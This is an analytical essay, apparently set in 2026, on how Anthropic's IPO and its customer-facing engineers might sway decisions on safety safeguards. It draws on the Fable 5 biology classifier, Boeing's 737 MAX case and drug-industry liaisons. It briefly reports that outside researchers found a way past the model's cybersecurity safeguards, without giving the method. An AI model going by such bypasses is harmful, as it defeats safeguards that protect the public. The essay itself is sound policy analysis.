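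Mowshowitz, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, read the filing closely and thought Anthropic was playing those dangers down. In his view, the filing mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treated aligning Anthropic's models as a mostly ordinary problem, and understated the company's willingness to bear real costs for safety. He thought Anthropic wanted credit for a great mission while sounding as much like a normal company as possible.

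Nolan called the same risk disclosures perhaps the wildest ever from a company planning to go public. The two judgments are compatible, since Nolan compared the filing with other prospectuses and Mowshowitz compared it with what Anthropic says elsewhere. Companies also have reason to list every risk they can think of, because investors can sue much more easily over a missing warning than an unnecessary one. The presence of a warning is therefore weak evidence of what executives believe. If Mowshowitz is right that safety spending was understated, that is stronger evidence, because it suggests that the company expected investors to dislike such spending.

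### The call to slow down, and the delay

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* in mid-September 2026, about six weeks before the public filing. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," Amodei (2026) wrote. He said that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer and that work on preventing harm needed time to keep up. He also warned that commercial incentives could spur "a race to the bottom" and make the risks worse.

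Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed about the incentives but objected that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. The company was preparing its IPO and telling investors about a possible $30 trillion market. Karpf allowed that Amodei's concern might be genuine but did not think the industry should police itself. A limit on everyone's pace would tend to protect whoever was ahead. But by Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic had been struggling against OpenAI in the third quarter, so it is not obvious that it would have gained the most from a limit. Altman and Elon Musk also responded favourably to the proposal, and they can't all have expected it to preserve a lead over the others.

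A developer can want every company to slow down and still refuse to do so alone, or even release a model sooner in the meantime. If it slows down alone, it loses customers to its rivals, but it loses much less under a rule that applies to everyone. Mowshowitz found this position in the prospectus in October. He concluded that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company, but would do the rest of what Amodei proposed only if the whole industry did. He also understood its core business plan to be using AI to improve AI, with a warning that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to do this. Amodei asked the public for slower progress, but by this reading the company told investors that its future depended on a process that would speed progress up.

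Anthropic did slow down by itself after it listed, though not by much. On 30 November, eleven days after its shares began trading, the company said it had put off pre-training its next model until at least January because of safety and security concerns (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from a vast body of text. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that over 100 staff were moving to safety work and that Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial". In the accompanying essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that keeping control of AI depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back".

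The dates are consistent with Anthropic having waited until it had sold its shares, but they would be the same if the concerns had only become serious in late November. Criticism from AI safety advocates had also been growing. Records of when staff first proposed the delay could show which explanation is right. If executives had decided on the delay before the IPO was priced, and it was important enough to affect investors, they should have disclosed it in the prospectus.

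### Danger as a selling point

A developer that calls its model too dangerous to release also tells investors that the model is powerful. Critics have long suspected AI companies of using such warnings as advertising, and an IPO makes that advertising more valuable. The obvious case is Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, less than two months before the company submitted its draft registration statement. Anthropic said it would not offer the model to the public because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to selected technology companies and maintainers of important software so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers found them.

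Several facts support the suspicion. Most outsiders could not test the model, so they had to rely heavily on Anthropic's description of it, and few people could use it enough to be disappointed. Many of the selected companies were large and valuable as customers. Withholding the model may also have cost Anthropic less than it seemed to, if the company lacked the computing power to serve it widely. It was certainly short of computing power by the third quarter, when it spent $5 billion on expensive short-term contracts.

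However, the partners, who included some of the best-informed companies in the industry, could check the central claim and would have found out if it were false. The people who maintain the affected programs confirmed and repaired flaws that Mythos had found, some of which had gone unnoticed for decades. Anthropic also gave up whatever it would have earned from a general release, and drew regulators' attention to the danger of its own products. A developer doesn't need a pending IPO to make such a claim, since OpenAI used a similar argument for the staged release of GPT-2 in 2019, long before it had any shares to sell to the public.

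The announcement of the delay in November offers a rough test of how investors respond. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news. Investors may have taken the delay as a sign of a powerful model or a responsible company. They may also have noticed that computers not being used for training could serve paying customers. OpenAI echoed the call for guardrails the same day, which may have raised hopes that the costly race would ease for everyone. One day's trading can't distinguish between these explanations, but it is evidence against the view that investors always punish a developer for delaying a release.

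Mowshowitz found that Anthropic played down danger in its prospectus. It would have had strong reason to stress danger there if it believed that doing so would help sell shares. This is one critic's reading, but it fits better with a company that saw frightening risks as a problem for the sale. The Mythos announcement probably helped Anthropic's reputation among investors, but there is little sign that Anthropic restricted the model for that reason.

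### What happened at other companies

Economists have studied thousands of IPOs, but not how they affect an AI developer's safety decisions. Comparing companies before and after an IPO is misleading, because they often list just after a success and would probably have done less well afterwards anyway. *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (Bernstein, 2015) instead compares American companies that completed an IPO with others that filed for one and then withdrew. Companies often withdraw when the stock market falls soon after they file, and market movements have little to do with the quality of any one company's research. Bernstein therefore used the Nasdaq's movement in the two months after filing to isolate the effect of listing.

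The companies that went public produced about as many patents as those that withdrew their IPOs, but other inventors cited the public companies' patents roughly 40 per cent less. Skilled inventors were more likely to leave the companies that went public, and those who stayed produced less influential work. These companies partly made up for this by hiring new inventors and buying other companies' inventions.

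An AI developer might likewise lose experienced safety staff once they can sell their shares, and their replacements might be less willing to challenge a release. But Bernstein measured patents in the years after a listing, and patents don't measure caution. His method also can't detect the effect of preparing to list, because the companies that listed and those that withdrew had all filed, so any distortion from the preparation would have affected both groups.

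In *Earnings Management and the Long-Run Market Performance of Initial Public Offerings* (1998), Teoh, Welch and Wong studied the accounts of more than 1,600 American companies around the time they went public, between 1980 and 1992. They focused on accruals, the part of reported profit that a company hasn't yet received in cash, which managers have some freedom in estimating. They estimated a normal level for each company from others in its industry, and treated any excess as a sign that managers had inflated profits. Over the next three years, the quarter of companies with the most aggressive accounts returned about 20 per cent less to shareholders than the quarter with the most conservative accounts.

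This suggests that managers used their discretion to make their companies look good at the sale, and that investors were fooled. Ball and Shivakumar (2008) dispute this in *Earnings Quality at Initial Public Offerings*. They found that British companies reported more conservatively when they went public, as you would expect if auditors, regulators and investors were watching more closely. They also argued that a company that spends the money it raises on inventory and credit to customers will have high accruals without any manipulation.

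The same dispute applies to AI developers. A developer can choose when to loosen a safeguard or publish a worrying test result, just as a manager has discretion over accruals, so it might bring good news forward or delay bad news. The scrutiny that comes with an IPO could equally make it more careful. But accruals directly affect the profits that investors use to value a company, while a biology classifier's threshold barely affects profits. The temptation should therefore be smaller for an AI developer, unless investors see biology as an important source of growth.

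The closest comparison to an AI developer deciding whether a capability is safe and good enough to release is a biotechnology company deciding whether to continue testing a drug. *Organizational Scope and Investment* (Guedj and Scharfstein, 2004) covers 235 cancer drugs that public companies put into clinical trials between 1990 and 2002. It compares young companies that had never brought a drug to market with established ones. The young companies were more likely to move a drug from the first phase of trials, which mainly tests safety, to the second, which looks for signs that it works. Yet their second-phase results were much less promising, and their drugs were less likely to go on to the third phase or win approval. Guedj and Scharfstein concluded that managers with only one viable drug were reluctant to give it up, while managers with several were more willing to drop the weak ones.

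All of these companies had already listed, so the study shows the effect of depending on one product rather than of an approaching IPO. Anthropic depends on its Claude models much as a young biotechnology company depends on its drug, while Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, has a search engine and many other businesses. Anthropic would therefore probably find it harder than Google DeepMind to hold back a whole model. Restricting a model's use in one science should be easier, because the company can still sell the model for everything else, as an established drug company can drop one drug and keep the others.

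The gap between young and established companies was widest where the young companies had large cash reserves. Those reserves let managers continue with a weak drug after a poorer company would have had to stop. Anthropic's reserves made it less dependent on a successful IPO, but by the same reasoning they could also help its managers go ahead with a model that they ought to hold back.

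## How could staff who work with scientific customers sway the decision?

A manager who sets the threshold for biology questions needs to know how much the current setting hinders scientists. She will often hear this from forward-deployed staff, who work inside or alongside customer organisations to make the developer's models useful there. These staff see the safeguard from the customer's side, and their own success depends on the customer's.

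### What forward-deployed staff do

The role of forward-deployed engineer comes from Palantir, an American company that sells data-analysis software to governments and businesses. It moved engineers out of its Palo Alto office to work beside customers who knew their jobs well but not software. Other companies have quickly copied the idea. *One of the fastest-growing jobs in Silicon Valley* (Fore, 2026) reports that advertisements for forward-deployed engineers were up more than 1,000 per cent in January to August 2026 on the same months of 2025. The median advertised salary was more than $188,000, compared with about $145,000 for traditional software engineers.

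A drug company might want a model to help choose which molecules to test next. The company's past results are in several old databases with inconsistent labels, and nobody knows how often the model would misread them. The forward-deployed engineer connects the model to the databases and builds an agent, a program in which the model carries out a series of steps on its own. She tests it on problems the company has already solved and stays until the scientists use it every day. If a biology safeguard interrupts the agent halfway through a task, her project stalls.

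OpenAI has a team that works with drug companies and research institutions. According to the job advertisement *Manager, Forward Deployed Engineer (FDE), Life Sciences*, OpenAI judges the team's manager partly by how far customers adopt its systems and partly by the quality of the feedback that reaches its product and research staff. In another advertisement, OpenAI asks its life-science engineers for feedback that "changes product and model roadmaps".

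Anthropic's *Forward Deployed Engineer*, a job advertisement listed under sales, is for engineers to work with the company's most strategic customers and find new uses for Claude. Anthropic's life-science engineers belong to a different department. Its *Applied AI Engineer, Beneficial Deployments (Life Sciences)* (2026) is for someone to work inside the Howard Hughes Medical Institute and the Allen Institute, two large American research organisations, and report back on what makes AI hard to use there. Its *Manager, Applied AI Engineering, Beneficial Deployments (Life Sciences)* (2026) is for someone to take responsibility for the technical success of projects at drug and biotechnology companies. The manager will also work with the safety teams to "set the standard for responsible deployment", and so will have a say in rules that could block those projects.

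The table compares the pay for these jobs with the pay in two more advertisements, OpenAI's *Forward Deployed Engineer (FDE), Life Sciences* (2026) and, for contrast, its *Account Director, Life Sciences*, a sales job.

| Job | Advertised salary | Other pay mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, life-science engineer | $220,000–280,000 | Shares, and performance bonuses for eligible staff |
| OpenAI, manager of life-science engineers | $252,000–335,000 | Shares |
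| OpenAI, life-science account director (sales) | $189,000–240,000 | Shares and commission |
| Anthropic, forward-deployed engineer | $200,000–300,000 | Shares, and possibly incentive pay |
| Anthropic, engineer at research institutes | $280,000–320,000 | No commission mentioned for this job |
| Anthropic, manager of life-science engineers | $320,000–405,000 | No commission mentioned for this job |

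Only the account director, who is responsible for revenue from each customer, has a stated commission. Neither company says what its engineers' bonuses or incentive pay depend on, so outsiders can't tell whether an engineer earns more when a customer spends more.

Both developers have also moved some of this work into separate companies. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced the OpenAI Deployment Company, which it controls and majority-owns. The new company started with more than $4 billion of investment and was to gain about 150 forward-deployed staff by buying Tomoro, a consulting firm. Anthropic announced a similar venture the same month with Blackstone, Goldman Sachs and another investment firm. In *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, Gergely guesses that any shares these staff receive will probably not be in OpenAI or Anthropic. However, he also thought, contrary to OpenAI's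 announcement, that OpenAI wasn't an investor in its own venture.

### The developers' interests in biology

Anthropic launched its first product for biologists, Claude for Life Sciences, in late 2025. It helps laboratories with literature reviews, protocols, data analysis and regulatory compliance, according to Tech Brew's *Anthropic’s new biology tools aim to expedite the R&D process*. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced partnerships with the Allen Institute and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, and said working with the Allen Institute would reveal failures that don't appear in more controlled settings.

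In April, Anthropic bought Coefficient Bio, a start-up less than a year old. Fierce Biotech's *Anthropic acquires stealth AI startup Coefficient Bio in $400M deal* cites reports that Anthropic paid $400 million in shares. Anthropic later confirmed the purchase but not the price, according to *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab as it ramps AI drug program* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Ya Libnan. Reuters also reported that Anthropic had built a laboratory for physical experiments near San Francisco, and that the chief executive of the drug company Novartis had joined its board.

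Eric Kauderer-Abrams, who leads Anthropic's life sciences team, said in May that most of the team's effort went into training Claude to match or exceed human experts in every part of biology. He also said that safeguards needed as much work as capabilities, according to SynBioBeta's *Anthropic Is Hiring Biologists, Building Wet Labs, and Betting Big* (2026). On 27 October, the day after filing publicly for its IPO, Anthropic published *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026), which described its own drug programmes, some for rare childhood forms of muscular dystrophy, and its work with six organisations, including the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb.

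Buntz (2026) reports in *For AI co-scientists to scale, scientists have to trust them* that OpenAI has a life sciences model, GPT-Rosalind, and named Amgen, Moderna and Thermo Fisher among the customers it was working with. Alphabet has its own drug-discovery company, Isomorphic Labs.

A developer that looks for drugs itself may gain from keeping a capability in-house. If its unreleased model can design a protein that public models can't, a biology restriction keeps competing drug developers from using the same tool, and the company can give safety as the reason. Anthropic's scientists already use unreleased models, and the company describes asking an internal research version of Claude to design small proteins that attach to scorpion neurotoxins. A customer with a similar project might be blocked. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic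 cut its biology blocks by about 85 per cent in August to reduce false positives but kept toxicology restricted.

This incentive is probably weak for now. Kauderer-Abrams said that Anthropic would do early-stage work in areas that drug companies don't find financially attractive, and it has not taken on human trials. Losing customers would reduce its revenue immediately, while a new drug takes years to earn any. But two people familiar with the work told Reuters that Anthropic had a trust problem, because customers may worry about what it learns from them while it runs competing programmes.

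### From a blocked request to a looser rule

Suppose a vaccine company uses an agent to compare how versions of a viral protein bind to human cells, and a classifier routes some of the steps to a weaker model. The results get worse, and a scientist complains to the developer's forward-deployed engineer, who works on site. A student whose work triggers the same safeguard has no such engineer to tell, so the developer hears most from customers big enough to have one.

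The engineer then uses the complaint to argue for changing the rule. She collects fifty blocked requests, asks the company's scientists to confirm that all fifty were harmless, and sends them to the product team as a test. The classifier may have been wrong to block all fifty. But the test contains no dangerous requests, because the customer has none to contribute, so a classifier that blocked nothing would get a perfect score.

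No customer complains when a safeguard lets a dangerous question through. In the earlier example of a million biology questions, loosening the threshold cut wrongly blocked questions from about 20,000 to 2,000 but let through 20 dangerous ones instead of 5. If one in a hundred people with a wrongly blocked question complains, complaints fall from 200 to 20. Anyone who judged the safeguard by its complaints would see a 90 per cent improvement and no downside, although four times as many dangerous questions now get an answer. Staff could then cite the remaining 20 complaints to argue for loosening the threshold again.

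A developer can also quiet a complaint by exempting one customer from the classifier. This may be the safer choice if the customer has good controls of its own. But it satisfies the people who complain most effectively, leaves everyone else with the same false positives, and removes much of the pressure to build a better classifier.

Staff may sometimes create the pressure before anyone has decided whether to restrict a capability. OpenAI said that its Deployment Company's engineers would "build for where OpenAI's frontier capabilities are headed", so that customers' systems improve as new models arrive. If an engineer designs a laboratory's system around an ability she expects the next model to have, she has in effect promised that ability to the customer. If safety staff later withhold it, she has to explain why the system doesn't work.

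### Loyalty, shares and promotion

An engineer who spends months in a laboratory gets to know the scientists and may come to care about the disease they study. In the experiments of Moore and colleagues, agents favoured their clients even when they were paid a flat fee and had known them for much less time. The job also encourages loyalty. Anthropic's engineers provide "white glove" support, which Gergely, reading a similar Google advertisement, half-jokingly translated as never saying no to anything the customer suggests.

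Promotion is probably a stronger motive for these staff than the value of their shares. If lifting a restriction raised the company's value by 0.2 per cent, an engineer with $2 million of its shares would gain about $4,000. By comparison, the midpoint of OpenAI's salary range for a manager of life-science engineers is about $43,500 a year higher than the midpoint for an engineer, and OpenAI judges both partly by whether customers adopt what they build. A safeguard that stops one important project could affect an engineer's career more than it affects the share price.

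These motives mostly favour looser rules. They could favour restriction if the engineer's customer already had an exemption, because a general release would give the customer's competitors the same help.

### The case for listening to them

An engineer in the laboratory knows what an experiment is for, who will handle the material and whether the team has the right licence, which a classifier may be unable to tell from the wording of a request. Her fifty examples could also help to train a better classifier. If the safety team never heard from her, it might keep a useless rule for years.

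Many of the blocks she reports may also be easy to remove safely. Buntz cites a spring 2026 survey of 300 industry leaders in which 54 per cent saw AI delivering value in regulatory submissions and reporting, but only 1 per cent saw it in the laboratory. A classifier could easily misclassify a safety report on a new medicine as a question about poisons, and someone who writes such reports with the customer would recognise the error at once.

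A staff member who works with scientific customers may also be the first to notice misuse. According to Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, Anthropic published five cases in September 2026 in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. Some experts doubted how alarming the cases were, but the users were scientists, and each request might have looked routine by itself. A staff member who saw the whole project could ask why it was changing direction. If she reported it, though, she might lose the customer and the friendships that came with it. The loyalty that leads her to argue against needless blocks could therefore also keep her from reporting a real danger.

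### Boeing's representatives of the regulator

No public evidence shows that forward-deployed staff have biased a restriction decision at any AI developer. Their job descriptions show only that they can reach the people who decide and have reasons to do so. The closest evidence on how people act in such a position comes from older industries.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, lets some Boeing employees do part of its certification work, checking whether aircraft meet its rules. Boeing pays these authorised representatives, but they are supposed to act for the FAA when they do this work. In November 2016, at the height of the 737 MAX certification work, Boeing surveyed them about undue pressure. The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) reports the results, which a whistleblower gave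 to Congress.

More than 520 people took part in the survey. Of the representatives who responded, 39 per cent believed they had experienced undue pressure, and 80 per cent of those had experienced it more than once. If all the participants answered the question, those figures represent roughly 200 and 160 people respectively. In their comments, respondents blamed heavy workloads, schedules and the "dual role" of people who were both the FAA's representatives and Boeing's technical experts. Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, told Congress that 97 per cent of employees in the survey understood how to report undue pressure, so knowing the procedure had evidently not prevented the pressure.

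The 737 MAX crashed twice, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. *Lawmakers Probing Boeing 737 Max Seek Safety Agency’s Employee Survey Records* (Claims Journal, 2020) reports that the FAA sent Boeing two letters of investigation about possible undue pressure, in June 2019 and March 2020. The survey doesn't show that pressure on a representative caused either crash, because it measured what people felt, and an employee who resisted the pressure would have answered the same way as one who gave in. The committee's Democratic staff, who wrote the report, blamed a series of faulty technical assumptions, a lack of openness by Boeing's managers and weak oversight.

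Forward-deployed staff have less power than Boeing's representatives, who could approve parts of an aircraft themselves. They also have less protection from pressure, since they owe no formal duty to a regulator. According to the Senate Commerce Committee, the aircraft certification law that Congress passed in December 2020 in response to the crashes made it unlawful for supervisors at makers of large passenger aircraft to interfere with the representatives' work. Interference includes threats, harassment and conflicting duties. A life-science manager at an AI company who must both satisfy drug companies and help set safety standards has the kind of dual role that the representatives complained about.

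### Drug companies' medical liaisons

Drug companies have a closer equivalent to forward-deployed staff in medical science liaisons, scientists who visit doctors and researchers to discuss the evidence on a drug. The American company Upjohn introduced the role in 1967. Sales representatives may promote a drug only for uses the regulator has approved, but liaisons can answer a doctor's unprompted question about other uses. To keep those answers honest, companies usually have liaisons report to the medical department instead of the sales department, and avoid tying their bonuses to prescriptions.

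The separation can fail. David Franklin, a microbiologist, became a medical liaison at Parke-Davis, part of Warner-Lambert, in 1996. He left within months and brought a whistleblower lawsuit alleging that the company used liaisons to promote Neurontin, an epilepsy drug, for unapproved uses. In 2004 Warner-Lambert agreed to plead guilty to criminal charges over its marketing of the drug and to pay $430 million. The Justice Department said the company's liaisons had often falsely presented themselves as scientific experts in a particular disease. Their title had made the sales message more believable. The case shows that an employer can keep the separate job title while managers set sales goals for the people who hold it, though one scandal can't establish how well the separation works at other companies.

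As in the drug companies' arrangement, OpenAI's account director earns commission, while its job advertisements for engineers mention no commission. But OpenAI still rewards its engineers for adoption, which is close to what a salesperson wants.

### What a developer could change

The first step is to stop tying the pay of anyone who advises on a safeguard to customers' spending or to adoption in that field. The company could choose a few staff to handle complaints about safeguards and judge them by the accuracy of their reports, including reports of misuse. Most forward-deployed engineers could then keep their current targets. Fixed pay would not remove the chosen staff's loyalty to the customer, though.

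Requests to loosen a rule should go through a single recorded channel. The engineer would submit the blocked examples, and safety staff would add how many more dangerous test questions the looser rule would let through, because no customer will supply that evidence. Reviewers should see the customer's name and value only after writing down their view, because people in the mock lawsuit judged the evidence less evenly when they knew which side they were on before reading it. The record would also help detect bias later. If the company granted 60 per cent of requests from its largest customers but 20 per cent of similar ones from small laboratories, it would have to explain the difference.

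Someone must be required to answer the concerns that staff raise through the channel. Ed Pierson, a senior manager at Boeing's 737 factory, warned in the summer of 2018 that production pressure was endangering safety and asked for a pause. He wrote to the whole board in February 2019, and again after the second crash, but told Congress that he never received a reply. The House Transportation Committee found no evidence that the production faults he described caused the crashes, but Boeing could not have known that when it received his first warnings.

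Recusal would keep an engineer out of a decision that affects a customer she has recently worked for. But the engineers who know most about a subject may all have worked for the same few customers. A company can still draw on their knowledge by letting them advise without a vote, as the US Food and Drug Administration does with the industry representatives on its drug advisory committees. The engineers would present the facts, answer questions and leave before the others decide.

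The engineer should also have to write down the best reason for keeping the rule she wants changed. A similar exercise worked well in the mock lawsuit. It would take her perhaps an hour, and if she couldn't think of a reason, the safety team would know to ask someone else.

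## What happened to biology access before Anthropic's listing?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, eight days after announcing the confidential draft filing for its IPO. Fable 5 had the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which only a small group of vetted organisations could use, but much stronger safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Fable 5 would automatically send certain requests, including some in biology and chemistry, to a less capable model. That model, Claude Opus 4.8, received almost every biology question, including those from virologists and from people trying to understand a blood test.

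### Why Anthropic blocked nearly everything

Earlier Claude models had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. Anthropic wrote at the launch that it was no longer certain this was enough, because the models had become better at practical scientific work and well-resourced groups might seek their help with very risky research.

*Five Things*, by the biosecurity newsletter writer mattsbiodefense (2026), highlights the main evidence in the system card, the document in which Anthropic reports a model's test results. In one exercise, general biologists working with Mythos 5 matched specialists in the subfield, and in 16 hours did analysis estimated to take 72.5 working days. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic judged that the model could help someone make known weapons but fell short of the next tier, which covers new ones. It called this judgment "much less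 clear" than for any earlier model. A judgment this close leaves plenty of room for bias, and Anthropic made it while preparing to list. Anthropic blocked nearly all biology in the public release, so that release depended less on the judgment being correct.

The broad block also let Anthropic release the model sooner. According to the company's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months while it improved the classifier. Anthropic knew the block would frustrate many harmless users, and accepted this because misuse in biology could be catastrophic.

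Launching the model without biology, rather than delaying it for everyone, suited Anthropic's finances as well as its safety case. Anthropic said the safeguards triggered in less than 5 per cent of sessions. Since nearly every biology question triggered them, biology can't have come up in much more than 5 per cent of sessions. If every session brought in the same revenue, a delay would have cost Anthropic about twenty times as much as launching without biology. The estimate is rough, because scientists who expected a block may not have tried the model.

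Benchmark results suggest that scientists would have run into the safeguards constantly and typical business customers hardly at all. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI first let Opus 4.8 answer whatever Fable 5 refused, then counted the refusals as failures. The change lowered Fable 5's score on Vals AI's overall index only from 75.14 to 74.92 per cent. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it lowered the score from 93 to 56 per cent and moved the model from second place to 94th.

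### The first complaints

Pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported that Anthropic had promoted Fable 5 as a tool for drug discovery. The block therefore affected some of the people Anthropic had aimed to impress with the launch. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* named Mike Famulare, who studies the spread of disease at the Gates Foundation, among those who reported unwanted fallbacks. The newsletter writer mattsbiodefense joked about "biologist erasure" after Fable 5 apparently declined to recognise a scientist as a person.

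Anthropic responded within two days, on 11 June. *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash* reports that ClaudeDevs, the company's account for software developers, apologised for hidden limits on AI research, a separate subject from biology. ClaudeDevs also said the company was already adjusting its biology and cybersecurity classifiers to trigger less often on harmless requests. It asked users to report mistaken blocks through a feedback button or an appeal form, though these reports, like customers' complaints, could reveal only false positives.

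### Offline for nearly three weeks

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that barred foreign nationals from using the models, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality at once, so it suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirms the reports of the shutdown and gives the company's account of it. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

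The problem concerned cybersecurity, not biology. Researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards and used it to identify several software flaws. Anthropic's tests showed that weaker models could find the same flaws, but the company still trained a new classifier, which blocked the technique more than 99 per cent of the time. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier would also flag harmless programming requests more often.

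The episode still matters for biology because it showed Anthropic that it could lose a whole product over a weak safeguard, a threat that had until then been hypothetical. After losing its best model for nearly three weeks, the company had a strong reason to avoid anything that might alarm the government again, especially with an IPO approaching. But the risk of another order depended partly on which weaknesses officials noticed. As mattsbiodefense pointed out, Britain's AI Security Institute had already made progress towards a broader way around the safeguards, and that had prompted no such order.

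The shutdown also shortened the public's use of Fable 5 under the original biology rules to about 40 days, three in June and 37 between the model's return and the August change. Meanwhile, Anthropic kept trying to attract scientists. On 30 June, the day the controls ended, it launched Claude Science, an app that brings together the tools researchers commonly use (Anthropic, *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is now available*, 2026).

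### The new rules of 7 August

Anthropic's biology classifier follows a "constitution" of written rules that separate allowed content from blocked content. Over several weeks, staff rewrote these rules to describe the exempt, harmless uses in much more detail, and asked internal and external experts for comments. They then produced new training data from the rules, retrained the classifier and tested it. On 7 August, Anthropic announced that the update had cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85 per cent across its products.

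After the update, Fable 5 could help people interpret a laboratory result, understand a symptom or study biology, and it could give doctors and nurses more support. It still handed over questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic said the model wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Constantin reports that the over-blocking had become a running joke by then, and quotes one observer who complained after the update that Fable 5 "still refuses to answer how babies are made".

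The fallback model had also changed, from Opus 4.8 to the newer Opus 5. Scientists and malicious users whose questions triggered the safeguard would therefore usually get better answers than in June. Anthropic said Opus 5 lacked Fable 5's ability in biology and couldn't give a malicious user as much help.

Anthropic did not name the experts who commented on the new rules, though their backgrounds probably affected which exemptions they pressed for. It could have published how many biosecurity specialists and how many customer-facing staff it consulted, and which of their suggestions it rejected, without helping attackers.

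### What the 85 per cent figure leaves out

Suppose someone tests the old and new classifiers on 1,000 harmless biology requests and 100 dangerous ones. The old classifier blocks 900 of the harmless requests and misses 1 dangerous one. The new classifier blocks only 135 harmless requests, which is 85 per cent fewer, but misses 5 dangerous ones. A company could truthfully announce the 85 per cent drop without telling readers that the number of missed dangerous requests had risen fivefold.

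A different classifier might make the same improvement for harmless users without missing any more dangerous requests. The table compares the two invented possibilities.

| | Old classifier | New classifier, looser | New classifier, more accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests blocked, out of 1,000 | 900 | 135 | 135 |
| Dangerous requests missed, out of 100 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Fall in harmless requests blocked | – | 85% | 85% |
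| Missed cases compared with before | – | Five times as many | The same |

Even the looser classifier might be the right choice. In the test, it allows 765 more harmless requests and misses 4 more dangerous ones, so it is an improvement if a missed case does less than about 191 times as much harm as a false positive. But dangerous requests make up a far smaller share of real use than of the test. With 100 dangerous requests in a million, as in the earlier example, the looser classifier would allow about 765,000 more harmless requests and still miss only 4 more dangerous ones, which raises the threshold to about 191,000 times as much harm. To judge the August update, an outsider would need the change in missed cases, the share of requests that are dangerous and some estimate of the harm.

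In August, Anthropic wrote that it had checked that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful content and for research with both good and bad uses, but it gave no rate for missed cases. "Generally" could describe a classifier that catches 95 per cent of dangerous requests or one that catches 99.9 per cent, and the first would miss fifty times as many as the second.

Anthropic had been more forthcoming about cybersecurity than about biology. At the launch it said that outsiders had spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a way to switch off the cybersecurity safeguards completely and had not found one. At the end of June it published the 99 per cent figure for the technique that Amazon found. The government had an obvious interest in that figure, because the technique had led it to act against the model. Anthropic may have good reasons to say less about biology, where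 publishing even a list of test questions could be dangerous, but a single percentage would reveal very little.

Anthropic's classifiers deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless, which the company calls a safety margin. In June, Anthropic explained that a larger margin in its cybersecurity classifiers meant fewer missed cases. It also helped against people who trick the classifier, since a small trick would usually unlock only requests inside the margin. In August, Anthropic said its biology update allowed many requests that had been inside the margin. By the June reasoning, shrinking the margin alone would increase the number of dangerous requests that get through, so the update was as safe as the old rules only if the retrained classifier was accurate enough to compensate. Anthropic said the classifier had become better at telling subtle cases apart, which may well be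 true, but it published no measurement of the improvement.

The 85 per cent figure also changed meaning. In August it described the fall in all biology-related fallbacks. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, published on 1 September, used it to describe how much less often the safeguards fired on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. If those requests had caused 80 per cent of the original fallbacks and research questions the rest, an 85 per cent fall in the first group alone would reduce the total by only 68 per cent. Both statements can be accurate if research questions caused very few of the fallbacks, which is plausible because the product has many more patients than virologists among its users.

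### Professional access and Anthropic's own laboratory

At the June launch, Anthropic had promised that some biomedical researchers and companies could join a trusted access programme within weeks. In August, *Claude accelerates protein design* called the programme one of the company's highest priorities, but Anthropic's most capable public model still blocked research tasks in the life sciences. On 27 August, in *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026), Anthropic offered scientists 10,000 free or discounted one-year subscriptions. Biologists and chemists who accepted would still have to use the Opus models for their research.

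The programme, called the Life Sciences Verification Program, appeared on 1 September with Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, again two versions of one model. Anthropic had developed it with the American government. Vetted professionals could use Mythos 5.1 with safeguards suited to research, while everyone else's research questions still went to the Opus models. The company had enrolled its first participants but was not yet taking general applications, and only American organisations could use Mythos 5.1. By November, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, life scientists could apply for access to the next version.

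Drug companies and research institutes, which include some of the most valuable customers in biology, waited much longer than people with everyday health questions. That counts against the simplest theory of commercial bias, that the company restores access first to whoever pays the most. But the drug companies could still use Opus while they waited, so Anthropic may have lost little of their business.

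The delay could also have helped Anthropic's own drug programme. At the June launch, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 had sped up parts of its protein designers' work about tenfold, and that nine of 14 targets had produced strong drug candidates, which it was investigating. When it tested Mythos 5.1, nearly half of the model's protein designs attached to their targets, compared with the 10 to 15 per cent that Anthropic gives as typical. Most outside scientists couldn't use either model for this work. The programme was also growing. Reuters reported on the company's new biology laboratory in an article that the Deccan Chronicle carried on 18 September.

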